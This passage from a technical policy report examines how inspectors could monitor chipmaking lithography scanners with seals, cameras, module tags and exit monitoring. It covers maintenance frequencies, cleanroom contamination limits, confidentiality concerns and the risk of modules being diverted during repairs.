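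Newer scanners may need to be opened more or less often. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) describes the NXE:3800E as having a more powerful laser, more droplets per second and a new system for managing tin. With more droplets per second, the collector mirror reaches a given number of pulses sooner. At 80,000 a second, a rate ASML had demonstrated on a development system by 2019, 200 billion pulses would take 29 days of continuous firing instead of 46. Better control of the tin could offset this by making the mirror last for more pulses.

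### Equipment states and availability

Fabs publish even less about openings than manufacturers do, but they record in detail what state each machine is in. They commonly use a standard called E10, which SEMI first published in 1986. It assigns every hour of a machine's life to exactly one of six states. FabTime (2009), a newsletter for fab managers, explains them as follows:

| State | What it covers |
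|---|---|
| Productive | The machine is processing wafers |
| Standby | The machine could run but is waiting, for example for wafers or an operator |
| Engineering | Engineers are using the machine for experiments |
| Scheduled downtime | Planned work, such as preventive maintenance and changing consumables |
| Unscheduled downtime | Repairs, waiting for repairs, and checks afterwards |
| Nonscheduled | The fab does not plan to use the machine, for example during a shutdown |

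Most openings should happen during scheduled or unscheduled downtime. A host can declare scheduled openings in advance, but can declare unscheduled ones only after something has failed. If an electronic seal recorded an opening while the log listed the scanner as productive, either the log would be wrong or somebody would have opened a cover that engineers can safely open during production. SEMI's E10 abstract refers to a related standard for automated reliability records, so many fabs probably already keep the kind of log an inspector would need.

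The engineering state is more open to dispute. INFICON's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* notes that, under E10, time when a machine was not usable counts as downtime even if engineers were working on it. INFICON, which supplies software to fabs, recommends recording such time as a subcategory of downtime, which suggests that not every fab does. An agreement would need one rule for all the fabs it covered, because otherwise two fabs could log the same kind of opening under different states.

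Availability, the figure manufacturers most often publish, is ambiguous too, because it may or may not include engineering time. In a 168-hour week, a scanner might be productive for 126 hours, on standby for 14, in engineering use for eight, in scheduled downtime for 12 and in unscheduled downtime for eight. FabTime explains that E10 counts the first three states as equipment uptime, which here comes to 88% of the week. Manufacturing time, which leaves out engineering, is 83%.

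Fomenkov reported in 2019 that NXE:3400B light sources at customers' sites had been available more than 85% of the time over 13 weeks. This figure excluded configuration repairs and upgrades, so total downtime was greater. According to Jones, the complete scanner was available 85% of the time on average in early 2020, and the best tenth 90%. ASML's target for the NXE:3400C was 95%, which Jones said DUV scanners already achieved. By mid-2021, availability of the EUV machines ranged from 75% to 95%, according to Chen.

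ASML's newest scanners, the High-NA series, have larger optics and print finer detail, but they have not yet reached the availability chipmakers expect. Bits&Chips' *ASML expects High-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* gives a target of 90% for the fourth quarter and 93% in the longer term. Ten of these scanners were running at four customers.

Availability figures put an upper limit on the hours of maintenance but are a poor guide to the number of openings, which matters more for seals. Availability of 85% means about 25 hours of downtime a week, and 95% means a little over eight, or 438 hours a year. Engineers could spend those 438 hours on 15 jobs of 28 hours each or on more than 200 jobs of two hours. Some downtime involves no opening at all, for instance when software crashes or the fab is waiting for a part.

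A job also takes longer than the time the door is open. The repair times that Fomenkov presented for the EUV source include diagnosing the fault, getting access, replacing the part and bringing the machine back into operation. If the log showed eight hours of downtime for a collector swap, an electronic seal might show the door open for only three. An inspector would need to know how long the door normally stays open for each job, because a suspiciously long opening would look ordinary if compared only with the logged downtime.

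### Estimates for each closure

Estimates for the rest of the machine have to be based mostly on how the parts work. Maas and colleagues name the main modules of an EUV scanner, including the stages, the illuminator and the projection optics, but give no service intervals for them. ASML's customers presumably have full schedules. Parties to an agreement would need those schedules and a few years of maintenance logs from several fabs before deciding where to put seals.

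The enclosure around the projection optics is the most likely to stay shut. Fomenkov and colleagues point out that the scanner's optical surfaces are very expensive to replace and very sensitive to contamination, so engineers have good reason to leave them alone. The stages contain motors, cables and hoses that move with every exposure and probably need occasional replacement. Electronics cabinets are easy to open and contain many parts that can fail separately. Engineers may open them several times a year, or more often on an unreliable machine.

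Electronic seals could record openings at these rates. If a single seal logged all 17 openings of an EUV source vessel in a year, with one entry per opening and one per closing, the 1,000-event memory that the IAEA asked for in 1998 would last about 29 years, far longer than the battery. Even on a cover that engineers opened every day, it would last 16 months. The older VACOSS seal, which stored ten events, would have filled up in less than four months on the source vessel.

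A passive seal makes sense only on closures that engineers open about once a year or less, because someone the inspector trusts has to replace it after every opening. Resealing a DUV laser would require one or two visits a year, plus any for unexpected repairs. Resealing an EUV source vessel could require a visit about every three weeks, counting work on both the droplet generator and the collector. The number of alarms at these rates would depend on how reliably the host records each opening.

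In the table below, "monthly" means an interval of a few weeks to about five months, and "yearly" means about six months to two years. Where the basis is a rough guess, the rate is inferred from the part's function rather than from published data.

| Opened | Closure | Scanner | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly or more | Ports for wafers and masks | Both | In regular use during production; cannot stay sealed on a working scanner |
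| Weekly or more | Covers near the immersion hood and wafer table | DUV | Rough guess: between weekly and monthly |
| Monthly | Access to the droplet generator | EUV | Estimate: every one to two months, from runtimes published in 2019 |
| Monthly | Door for swapping the collector | EUV | Estimate: every two and a half to five months, from a figure published in 2021 |
| Monthly | Cabinets for electronics, pumps and cooling | Both | Rough guess |
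| Monthly | Cabinets of the carbon dioxide laser in the sub-fab | EUV | Rough guess |
| Yearly | Laser cabinet | DUV | Published in 2017: every seven to eight months; estimate for the redesigned chamber: nine to eleven months |
| Yearly | Covers of the reticle stage | Both | Rough guess |
| Yearly | Vacuum covers of the wafer stage | EUV | Rough guess |
| Yearly | Enclosure of the beam between the two floors | EUV | Rough guess |
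| Almost never | Housings of the illuminator and projection optics | Both | Rough guess |
| Almost never | Joints of the main frame and its fixings to the floor | Both | Rough guess: mainly when the host moves or dismantles the scanner |

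## Can seals and cameras be used in a cleanroom without harming production?

Seals and cameras designed for a cleanroom could probably stay on the outside of a scanner without harming production. Almost any device added behind the covers would put the mirrors, masks or wafers at risk. The IAEA's metal cap seal would be a poor choice in either place. Fabs can keep cameras clean fairly easily, but they have strong commercial reasons to object to the pictures.

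### Cleanroom classes

The standard ISO 14644-1 sorts cleanrooms into nine classes by the number of particles in the air, with class 1 the cleanest. The Engineering ToolBox's *Clean Rooms* gives the formula behind the classes:

C = 10^N × (0.1/D)^2.08

Here N is the class, D is a particle size in micrometres, and C is the maximum number of particles of that size or larger allowed per cubic metre of air. For class 5 and particles of 0.5 micrometres, C is 100,000 × 0.2^2.08, or about 3,517, which the standards body ISO (2015) rounds to 3,520 in its table. Each class allows ten times as many particles as the class below it.

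Particle limits differ between parts of a fab. NY CREATES's *Cleanroom Protocol Requirements* (2024), the rules of a research fab complex in Albany, New York, uses an older American standard that counts particles per cubic foot. Most of the main floors must meet class 100, which is practically the same as ISO class 5, and the sub-fabs must meet class 1000, or ISO class 6. The rules set no separate class for lithography. Mini-environments, the small enclosures where machines handle uncovered wafers, must meet class 1, or about ISO class 3.

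The inside of a scanner probably has to be at least as clean as a mini-environment. ASML assembles its machines in ISO class 1 cleanrooms in the Netherlands, according to ASML's *Inside the insanely clean, precise world of high-tech manufacturing*. That class allows ten particles of 0.1 micrometres per cubic metre, one ten-thousandth of the limit for class 5. A seal that is clean enough for the room around a scanner could therefore be much too dirty for the inside of the machine.

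Much of an EUV scanner operates in a vacuum, where a limit on airborne particles makes little sense. ASML instead grades the cleanliness of the parts on a scale from 1 to 5, with limits for both particles and molecules. According to *Make it clean* (2024), Mikroniek's report on two Dutch engineering conferences, an ASML engineer said that particles matter most around the mask and the wafer, where they cause defects in chips, while molecules matter most around the mirrors, which they gradually degrade.

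An ISO class also leaves out some of the worst contaminants. ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that the standard covers particles between 0.1 and 5 micrometres and cannot describe their chemical nature. A room could meet class 5 even if its dust contained copper. Particles too small for the standard to cover can also do damage. Semiconductor Digest, a trade magazine, gives a rule of thumb that a particle might ruin a chip if it is larger than a third of the feature size. The finest lines an EUV scanner prints are about 13 nanometres wide, so a five-nanometre particle could be enough.

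### Copper, cut wires and broken glass

According to Nuclear Engineering International, the metal cap seal is made of copper and brass, and copper moves through silicon unusually fast. Copper atoms sit in the gaps between silicon atoms and hop from one gap to the next. Each hop takes about 0.18 electronvolts, only about seven times the typical thermal energy at room temperature. Shi, He and colleagues (2026) calculated a similar value of 0.15 electronvolts in *Hybrid functional calculation of electrical activity and complexing mechanism of Cu-related defects*. They note that copper may cause failures of the gate oxide, the thin insulating layer inside a transistor.

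Fabs nevertheless use a lot of copper. *Ab initio study of subsurface diffusion of Cu on the H-passivated Si(001)* (2024) describes it as a very common contaminant, especially since manufacturers adopted it for the wiring in chips. To control it, fabs keep copper work in separate areas, where staff sometimes wear suits of a different colour, according to Electronics360's *Semiconductor Value Chain*. R&D World, a research magazine, reports that copper spreads mainly by contact, for instance when a robot touches a contaminated wafer and then a clean one.

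A copper seal on an outer panel would never touch a wafer, so it would be unlikely to contaminate one directly. An engineer who handled the seal and then reached inside for a module or the wafer table could more plausibly carry copper in on their gloves. Changing gloves would reduce the risk, but a host might still refuse to accept what remains, because the damage can continue long after the contact. RIT, a university in Rochester, New York, warns users of its small fab that copper can get from a chemical bath into a furnace, which then contaminates later wafers. The IAEA's field verifiable passive seal largely avoids the problem because its body is aluminium and polycarbonate.

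Removing a seal may release more particles than leaving it in place. Cutting the metal cap seal's wire can shed metal fragments and leave frayed ends. To contain the fragments, the inspector could cut the wire inside a small bag or next to a vacuum nozzle while the scanner's covers are still closed. Electronic seals avoid debris from cutting because an engineer can detach and reattach the loop, though repeated use of the connector could also wear off particles. Before choosing a design, the parties could open and close samples hundreds of times in a test chamber and count the particles released.

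Some seals contain glass or ceramic because these materials break into pieces that are hard to put back together. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, a Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) describes a glass prototype developed with the IAEA and a ceramic seal from two American laboratories. In a fab, an engineer who hit such a seal with a trolley could scatter fragments next to a scanner, so the seal would need a case to catch the pieces.

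Adhesive labels have different problems. NY CREATES bans ordinary sticky tape, paper and cardboard from its cleanrooms, and staff wipe everything they bring in with 10% isopropyl alcohol in water, which a label's ink and glue would have to survive. Glue can also outgas (slowly release molecules into the air), and any residue it leaves on a panel collects dust. Staff would have to remove the residue carefully, because pure isopropyl alcohol can set off the gas alarms in some of the Albany cleanrooms and might force an evacuation.

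### Behind the covers

An EUV scanner's mirrors tolerate very little contamination. In the presentation *EUV optics lifetime*, ASML researcher van Kampen (2016) calculates that if each of about ten mirrors loses 1% of its light, the machine loses roughly 10% of its productivity, since 0.99^10 is about 0.90. About five atomic layers of carbon on each mirror, or a fifth of one layer of tin, would be enough to cause this loss.

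Glue, plastic and cable insulation can supply the carbon. They release hydrocarbons (compounds of carbon and hydrogen), which drift through the vacuum and stick to a mirror, where EUV light breaks them up and leaves a film of carbon. Van Kampen estimates that the film grows by about 0.01 nanometres a day if the hydrocarbon pressure is 10^-12 millibars, roughly a millionth of a billionth of atmospheric pressure. At that rate, a film one nanometre thick, or about five atomic layers, would take about 100 days to form. If growth stays proportional to pressure, a seal that raised the pressure tenfold would shorten this to ten days. Hydrogen in the scanner removes some of the carbon, so the film would grow more slowly in practice, but the example shows how little a seal could be allowed to release.

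Water is also a problem because EUV light splits it and the products oxidise the mirrors. In many vacuum systems, operators drive out water by heating the whole chamber, but van Kampen points out that this is impossible in a lithography machine. A damp component would therefore keep releasing water for a long time. Sandia's experimental colour-changing seal would be unsuitable because it contains water beads.

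Brass would be worse than pure copper in a vacuum because it contains zinc, which evaporates easily. The German accelerator laboratory DESY allows pure copper in its ultra-high-vacuum systems but not brass. RIT keeps zinc out of its standard equipment for coating wafers because the metal would keep settling on later wafers. These rules were written for other equipment, but they suggest that the metal cap seal should not be used inside a scanner.

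Hydrogen can worsen contamination from certain metals. *Recent status of resist outgas testing for metal containing resists at EIDEC* describes preliminary experiments at a Japanese research centre in which metal contamination appeared on a test sample only when hydrogen was present. Reactive hydrogen probably turned the metal into a gas. Hydrogen cleaning did not remove the contamination from samples coated with ruthenium, a metal also used as a protective layer on EUV mirrors. The experiments concerned metals in the light-sensitive coating on wafers, so the metals in a seal would need separate tests.

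Particles from a seal can do damage only if they come loose, travel and land somewhere sensitive. An ASML presentation published by EUV Litho describes measures against each step, including gas flows that keep particles away from the mask. These flows might protect the mask from particles shed by a seal elsewhere in the vessel, but the designers planned them for the machine as built, and adding an object could change the flow. DUV scanners have no vacuum to contaminate, but Semiconductor Digest notes that airborne molecules can still haze their lenses.

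An inspector may not need a device inside the vacuum, because a loop seal across the outside of the door could be enough. Smartt and Gastelum also describe sensors that detect a change in the environment inside an enclosure, such as its pressure. An EUV vessel has to return to normal pressure before engineers can open its door, so a pressure gauge would record every opening without an extra seal in the vacuum. The gauge would not show which door they opened, and the inspector would need a record that the host could not erase.

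### Heat, static and radio signals

Powered seals and cameras give off a little heat. A camera might use ten watts, about a tenth of what an engineer's body gives off. NY CREATES keeps its cleanrooms within about one degree of 20°C, and a few cameras would hardly affect that. But the same ten watts could spoil a machine's accuracy if released next to its optics or stages. A metre of aluminium expands by 23 nanometres when it warms by one thousandth of a degree, which is more than the width of the finest EUV lines. Scanner designers use materials that expand less, but an inspector's device should still not touch the parts that position the mask or wafer.

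Static electricity attracts particles, and a spark can damage a mask. NY CREATES requires everyone who enters its mask area to have protection against static discharge. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2018 Update* (2019) notes that the risk increases in dry air. Plastic seals can build up a charge even without a power supply, so a polycarbonate seal near masks might need a conductive coating or have to be replaced with one made of a different plastic.

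Radio signals from a wireless seal could in principle disturb sensitive electronics. But staff at NY CREATES are allowed to carry mobile phones on the outside of their suits, so some radio transmitters are acceptable in at least one working fab. A host could still ask for a wired seal near a particular instrument, or limit transmissions to times when the scanner is idle.

The judgements in the table below are inferences from the devices' materials and how they work. A host would want particle counts and outgassing tests before accepting any of them.

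| Device | Outside the covers | Behind the covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cap seal | Poor choice: copper on gloves, fragments from the cut wire | Unsuitable, because the brass contains zinc |
| Field verifiable passive seal | Promising, with protection against static | Doubtful: the plastic could outgas |
| COBRA seal | Possible, if its body retains the pieces of cut fibre | Doubtful, for the same reasons |
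| Glass or ceramic seal | Only in a case that catches fragments | Unsuitable |
| Adhesive label | Only with approved glue and backing | Unsuitable near optics |
| Electronic seal | Promising, because nobody has to cut it | Unsuitable near optics and stages |
| Camera | Promising, if its housing is sealed | Unsuitable |

### What a camera would see

Fabs usually light their lithography areas with yellow lamps that leave out ultraviolet and blue light, because photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on a wafer, can react to both. On camera, white objects look yellow and blue ones look almost black, and later correction cannot restore colours that were missing from the light. The camera can still show shapes and movement, but an inspector might not be able to tell two coloured cables apart or see the colour of somebody's suit. Software trained on pictures taken in white light would need new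 tests under yellow light.

The lighting also affects how an inspector reads seals. Smartt and Gastelum describe a seal coating that glows under ultraviolet light. The yellow lamps are meant to exclude ultraviolet, so an inspector would have to read such a seal well away from uncovered wafers. Sandia's colour-changing seal turns brown when somebody damages it, and its developers say the stain is very easy to see within 24 hours. Under yellow light, both the stain and the pattern of coloured beads that identifies the seal could be harder to recognise.

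In most of the Albany cleanrooms, staff wear full suits and hoods, with masks for many tasks, so a camera could count them and follow their movements but would rarely show who they were. Badges worn outside the suit would be legible only at close range. An inspector who needed names could compare the camera's count with the host's record of who had used a badge to enter.

During maintenance, engineers, trolleys, lifting equipment and removed panels can crowd the space around a scanner, possibly blocking a single head-height camera's view of an open door for hours. Two cameras on opposite sides would leave fewer blind spots. A camera above the machine would have a better view, but cleanroom air usually flows down from filters in the ceiling and would carry any particles from the camera towards the machine. Cameras mounted on the walls beside the scanner are therefore safer, with additional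 cameras at the exits and in the sub-fab. An exit camera can show that a large object has left the room, even if it can't show what an engineer does inside the machine.

### Emergency access and interlocks

A seal must never delay somebody who has to open a machine in an emergency. Having to find cutters for a wire loop could slow them down, so the loop should have a weak point that an engineer can break by hand. Nobody should have to remove a seal before using an emergency switch, fire equipment or an escape door. The agreement would also have to let the host open any cover immediately and report it afterwards. Alarm records could help the inspector confirm the report.

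A badly placed loop or bracket could hold down an interlock, a type of safety switch, and let the EUV source's laser keep firing with a panel open. An inspector's device should not be part of the safety circuit, since a fault in the device could stop production or disable the protection. Near hydrogen lines, any powered device would have to be unable to ignite a leak.

The inspector would have to follow the fab's safety rules too. At NY CREATES, everyone who enters a cleanroom needs training. Staff submit a form five days before maintenance on machines that contain hazardous materials, unless safety staff have already approved the work as routine. Such forms could also help an inspector check whether staff had planned to open a machine.

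### The objection to filming

A host's strongest objection to cameras will probably be that they would reveal trade secrets. Pictures could show which machines a fab has, how long each step takes, what is on an engineer's screen, or which customer's wafers are waiting. When the covers are open, they could also show the inside of ASML's machine, which the fab may not have the right to reveal. NY CREATES prohibits photographs and videos in most of its cleanrooms without a permit, and even then allows only dedicated or work-issued devices. It also admits only company-owned computers with up-to-date antivirus protection. An inspector's handheld seal reader, which takes photographs, would need an exception to both rules.

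One way to protect the host's secrets is to fix the camera's view so that it shows only a door, a sealed cover or the route by which modules leave. A fab version of the IAEA's camera would need its pan and zoom disabled. The host could examine a sample picture before agreeing to the camera's position. After that, any movement of the camera would have to trigger an alarm, because even a small turn could expose a secret or leave an exit out of view.

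Masking blacks out part of the picture, such as a computer screen. A metal plate in front of the lens is easier for the host to check than software masking, since no program can reveal what the plate covers. But a masked area is also a blind spot, and the camera would not serve its purpose if somebody could carry a module out through it.

Low resolution hides detail across the whole picture. If a camera covers a width of eight metres with 320 pixels, each pixel represents 2.5 centimetres. A person half a metre wide would cover about 20 pixels, enough to follow, while text on a screen would be unreadable. A part five centimetres wide would cover only two pixels, so the inspector could miss it. Low resolution also does not hide how busy a machine is, which a competitor might want to know.

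Processing pictures inside the camera could protect the host better than blurring, because the camera would send out only a short result, for example that two people opened the left-hand cover at 02:15 and left without a large object. But the inspector would have to trust the software, and might never find out if it misidentified a module as a toolbox.

Keeping the original pictures in encrypted storage at the fab would allow a later check. The host and the inspector could each hold one of two keys, both needed to decrypt the pictures, and use them only after an unexplained opening. Both would still need proof that the camera collected only what they had agreed to. The host would also have to agree in advance when it must use its key, because otherwise it could refuse when the inspector most needed the pictures.

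The IAEA takes pictures of some fuel containers only when a seal opens. Doing the same in a fab would be less helpful for confidentiality. There would be far fewer pictures, but they would show the scanner with its covers open, when there is most to hide. A camera aimed at the route engineers use to enter and leave, rather than at the opening, would avoid many of these views and still show what they carried away.

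## What if a scanner is removed piece by piece?

Fabs routinely send modules away for repair and install replacements, so a host could take a monitored scanner apart over time without an unexplained opening. Suppose the host reports that a wafer stage has failed. It declares the opening, the times in the electronic seal's memory match the declaration, and the cameras show engineers wheeling one crate in and another out. But the removed stage still works, and it goes to another building instead of a repair shop. The host gains a working stage, while the scanner runs on a spare from the manufacturer. A host without a spare could install a worn stage from an old machine and accept slower or less accurate printing. At the next visit, the inspector finds the covers closed, the seals in order and the right tag on the frame, but none of this shows which stage is inside.

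A DUV scanner has tens of thousands of parts in roughly a dozen main groups, according to TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. A host that falsely reported one failure in each group could therefore obtain most of a second machine, and could spread the reports over a year or two of normal maintenance. Reassembling the parts would be much harder than removing them, because somebody would have to align them and get the control software to work. ASML's list of EUV machines would not reveal such losses.

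Swapping parts can also make a declared scanner better than the one the inspector examined. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* relays a Financial Times report that fabs have fitted ASML's immersion scanners with wafer stages, optical elements and sensors bought on secondary markets. Some of the parts came from machines dismantled outside China, and independent engineers installed them. Upgrades are hard to tell from ordinary replacements, especially if the manufacturer did not do the work. If an agreement limited the number of scanners, a host could use such upgrades to raise output without adding a machine.

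### Which modules are worth tracking?

Nobody could track every part, so the parties would have to choose a few, much as UN inspectors in Iraq concentrated on "critical points" in production. Export controls are an obvious place to start choosing. The Dutch export rules, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), cover the listed equipment and any parts and accessories specially designed for it. A year later, the Dutch government said ASML needed a licence even to send spare parts and software updates for restricted machines it had already sold to Chinese customers (Taipei Times, 2024).

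But these rules don't reliably show which parts are scarce, because a specially designed part may still be easy to replace. The Dutch foreign ministry made a similar point in written answers published by the television news programme Nieuwsuur (2025). It said that a machine needs all its parts, but not all of them have a strategic role. The ministry leaves some uncontrolled because they are less advanced and easy to buy elsewhere, so requiring a licence would achieve little.

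Nieuwsuur had asked because it found that ASML had supplied parts in 2024 to Chinese customers with links to the defence industry. One customer, a research institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, received a part for adjusting a chipmaking machine. The reporters said experts considered the part crucial. In a reply published by Nieuwsuur (2025), ASML described the items as older, generic parts and materials that needed no licence. Judith Huismans of the research institute RAND Europe wanted governments to consider controls on parts as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML under fire for selling DUV equipment to Chinese firm*. In *ASML deserved better*, China expert van der Lugt (2025) objected that Nieuwsuur had not said which parts ASML delivered or for which systems.

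Both sides could be right, since a part can be indispensable and still be easy to buy. A scanner stops if its cooling pump fails, but there is no point in tagging the pump if several suppliers sell another. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), told parliament in June that the MATCH Act would cover components too, and that governments would refuse licences by default. Such a blanket rule may suit an embargo, but an inspector with limited time needs a shorter list. Whether a module belongs on that list depends mainly on whether the host could get it elsewhere and whether anyone could use it without the rest of the machine.

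The projection optics belong on the list for both reasons. Zeiss, the German company that makes them, says it sells its lithography optics only to ASML. Two people told the Financial Times that the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng uses Zeiss projection lenses in its own DUV scanner, and industry insiders told the newspaper that such lenses were available on China's secondary market. TNW had not verified the account, but if it is right, a lens can work in a scanner of a different make. Yuliangsheng expected to build 12 machines by the end of 2026, so even a few diverted lenses would matter.

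Engineers almost never take the projection optics out of a working scanner, so the lenses on the secondary market probably came from retired machines, though the reports do not establish this. Monitoring would have to continue after a scanner was retired, until the inspector had accounted for its optics. EUV mirrors are harder to use elsewhere because they need a vacuum and an EUV light source. But the mirrors might be the hardest part to obtain for a team that had built its own source.

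A complete DUV laser would also be worth tracking. Cymer and Gigaphoton dominate the market, and Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that it is difficult to make a powerful laser run very stably. The laser is separate from the scanner, so engineers could probably adapt it to another scanner. They might have several to choose from, since Euronext carried a report that leading Chinese chipmakers were due to receive Chinese-made immersion scanners in 2026. The laser's replaceable chamber is less useful alone because it fits only a compatible laser and wears out.

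An EUV collector mirror or droplet generator works only in a light source of the design it was built for. Each lasts months at most, so anyone running a secret EUV machine on diverted parts would need a steady supply. An inspector would be more likely to notice repeated losses than a single theft.

Wafer stages are scarce, but they depend more on the rest of the machine. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* names VDL as a key supplier of the EUV scanner's wafer stage, which positions the wafer to within a nanometre and checks its position 20,000 times a second. A stage can't do this without matching sensors and control software, so it would be most useful to somebody with another scanner of the same family.

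A broken module can still be useful for copying, because engineers can measure most of a broken stage as well as a working one. Critics of the MATCH Act warn that Chinese chipmakers could take apart and copy the scanners they have, according to IO+. Tracking the modules would do little to prevent copying, since a host can study a declared scanner during any long repair.

### Tagging the modules

One way to detect a substitution is to tag each important module and check the tag whenever the module goes in or out. The simplest tag is a serial number or bar code, according to NTI's *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures*. Manufacturers presumably number their modules already, so checking the numbers would cost little and would expose mistakes in the paperwork. But a host could engrave the same number on another module, or unscrew the number plate and move it.

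A reflective particle tag is much harder to copy. It consists of small reflective particles scattered at random in epoxy, a hard glue. Different particles shine depending on the direction of the light, so a forger would have to reproduce the position and tilt of each one. In *Analog Video Authentication and Seal Verification Equipment Development*, Weeks, Phillips and colleagues describe a reader with a camera and four lamps, one in each corner, that photographs the tag under different lighting. Software then lines up the new pictures with the old ones and switches rapidly between them, which makes any difference appear to flash.

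In November 2011, Weeks and colleagues used the reader with more than 100 tags and seals in an international exercise on dismantling nuclear weapons. In earlier exercises, inspectors had held the camera by hand, and aligning each large picture could take minutes. The new reader's adapters held the camera in the same position every time, which made the comparison practical. Several members of the host's team could take good pictures without training. Fab engineers could probably do the same at night, when no inspector was there, if the inspector had a way to trust the pictures.

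Epoxy and other glues would be unwelcome inside an EUV scanner. For modules that work in a vacuum, the inspector could instead measure the surface, for example by photographing the fine machining grooves on a metal flange. This adds no material, but cleaning or repair could change the surface, so the inspector should record several places, preferably ones that service staff have no reason to touch.

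A tag check would reveal that the stage going into a scanner was not the declared one, or that a crate contained a different stage from the one engineers had just removed. It would not show whether the removed stage had failed. It could also miss a change inside the module, because somebody could keep the tagged casing and replace the motors and sensors inside. The check requires the host to give the inspector, or a trusted camera, a close view of each module while it is out of the machine. The inspector also needs access to every installed module and every spare before monitoring begins.

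Once all legitimate modules have tags, any untagged one is evidence of a violation. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017) explain in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* that tags turn a numerical limit into a ban on untagged items. An inspector who found an untagged wafer stage in one fab would not have to count the stages in every other fab to show a violation. Manufacturers, including any Chinese ones, would have to tag new modules before delivery. Tags can't directly reveal a hidden stock of untagged modules, but a host that kept one would need separate places to store, install and repair them.

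### Sealing joints and watching exits

Seals on a few joints would disturb production less than tags on many modules. The best joints to seal are those that engineers almost never open, such as those on the projection optics housing, on the main frame, and between the frame and the floor. If the optics can come out only through one sealed joint, an intact seal shows that they are still inside. A broken seal would be unusual enough to justify a visit to examine the optics closely.

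These seals would not protect the modules that engineers exchange regularly. A host could replace the stages, the laser and most of the electronics without breaking any seal on the frame or optics. The inspector would need access to the machine when first applying the seals and after any rare repair, but not at each routine exchange. The inspector would also need the manufacturer's drawings to be sure that no other joint gives access to the optics. If a joint is inside the vacuum, the inspector may have to seal an outer door instead, and engineers may open that door much more often.

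Cameras at the exits do not depend on the scanner's design. A complete laser or projection lens has to leave by a door large enough for its crate, and probably on lifting equipment. If the host has declared no shipment that day, the inspector can ask what was in the crate. The cameras need to cover every door that large on both floors, as well as the loading dock. They would record the fab's goods traffic, which is sensitive, but not the inside of the machine.

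Exit monitoring becomes harder as the parts become smaller. DeLand and colleagues make this point about nuclear warheads, which fit into many more buildings than missiles do and are harder to stop at a site's perimeter. In a fab, the parties might agree to check every crate longer than 60 centimetres. A sensor or circuit board would pass unnoticed, and a disassembled stage might too. The optics would be harder to smuggle out this way because taking them apart would destroy their alignment.

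Exit cameras alone would also miss the false failure report, since a crate declared to contain a failed stage would still contain a stage. Checking the stage's tag at the dock might mean opening clean packaging and contaminating a module worth repairing. It would be better to photograph the tag in the cleanroom, seal the crate there and check only the crate's seal at the dock. The exit camera would then reveal undeclared crates, and the tag would reveal a wrong module in a declared crate.

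| Response | Detects | Misses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module tags | A module other than the declared one | False claims of failure; new parts in a tagged casing | A close view of every tracked module at each exchange |
| Seals on rarely opened joints | Removal of the optics or dismantling of the frame | Substitution of routinely exchanged modules | The machine at the start and after rare repairs; design drawings |
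| Exit monitoring | Undeclared removal of large parts | Small parts; false labels on declared crates | All large exits and the loading dock |

### The Buddy Tag

A host might refuse to have any device attached to its machines. Sandia faced this problem with nuclear weapons in the early 1990s and proposed the Buddy Tag, which the host keeps near the object it stands for. In 2017 DeLand and colleagues revived the idea for warheads and built a prototype at Sandia and Princeton University.

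The inspector gives the host exactly one Buddy Tag for each declared object. The host may use any tag for any object, but it must be able to produce enough tags at each site. When the inspector announces a visit, traffic into and out of the site stops or nearly stops, and the host switches the tags on. Motion sensors in each tag then detect whether anyone moves it. The tag must register a move of more than one metre but ignore one of less than 0.75 metres, so that ordinary vibration does not cause an alarm. After 24 or 48 hours without a forbidden move, a green light comes on. The inspector checks that the tags are genuine and counts the tags and the objects. If there are more objects than tags, the host has broken the limit.

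Suppose a host declares 40 spare wafer stages at five fabs and receives 40 tags, but has 42 stages. It can't bring in two more tags after the inspector has chosen a fab. If it keeps the whole shortage at one fab, a random visit has a one-in-five chance of finding it. Ten independent visits would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10). The host could avoid detection by moving the two extra stages to an undeclared building, where the Buddy Tag would not help.

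The host could keep the device in a cupboard far from any wafer, so it would suit a cleanroom in that respect. Cost would not be a serious obstacle, because the prototype's motion sensor and metal enclosure each cost several thousand dollars, which is very little next to the price of a scanner. Stopping the traffic would be more expensive, although an agreement could perhaps limit the stop to crates large enough to hold a tracked module.

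However, a Buddy Tag shows only how many objects the host may have and doesn't identify them. Reviewers of the concept repeatedly objected that a host could display a mock-up and hide the real warhead elsewhere. In a fab, the host could likewise display a worn wafer stage and hide a working one, since either would count as one stage. DeLand and colleagues suggest sealing the containers or measuring a random sample of the objects, but either would bring back some of the intrusion the host wanted to avoid.

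The inspector also has to see the objects to count them. Spare modules in a storeroom are easy to count, but installed ones are behind covers that the host would have to open. Complete scanners are visible, but no one could move one between two fabs in a day to deceive an inspector, so counting them without tags would be enough. Buddy Tags would therefore be useful mainly for spares. If a host refuses devices on its scanners, it is probably better to offer to measure existing surface features and watch the exits.

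### A wafer stage goes abroad for repair

Suppose a wafer stage in a DUV scanner starts to position wafers inaccurately. The fab replaces it with a spare and sends the faulty stage to the manufacturer's repair shop in the Netherlands. Some weeks later, the repaired stage returns to the fab's storeroom as a spare. To track the stage throughout, the inspector would need the following records.

| Step | Record needed | Who or what provides it |
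|---|---|---|
| The stage fails | Error log, and a declaration naming the failed stage and the spare | Host |
| Engineers exchange the stages | Times of opening and closing; pictures of both tags | Electronic seal; tag reader |
| The host packs the failed stage | Crate number and weight; picture of the crate's seal | Host |
| The crate leaves | Picture at the exit; transport document | Exit camera; carrier |
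| The crate arrives abroad | Check of the crate's seal and the stage's tag; confirmation of the fault | Repair shop |
| Technicians repair the stage | List of replaced parts; new reference picture if the tagged surface has changed | Repair shop |
| The stage is shipped back | Export licence; customs declaration naming the stage | Manufacturer; Dutch customs |
| The stage arrives at the fab | Picture of the tag; entry in the list of spares | Host |

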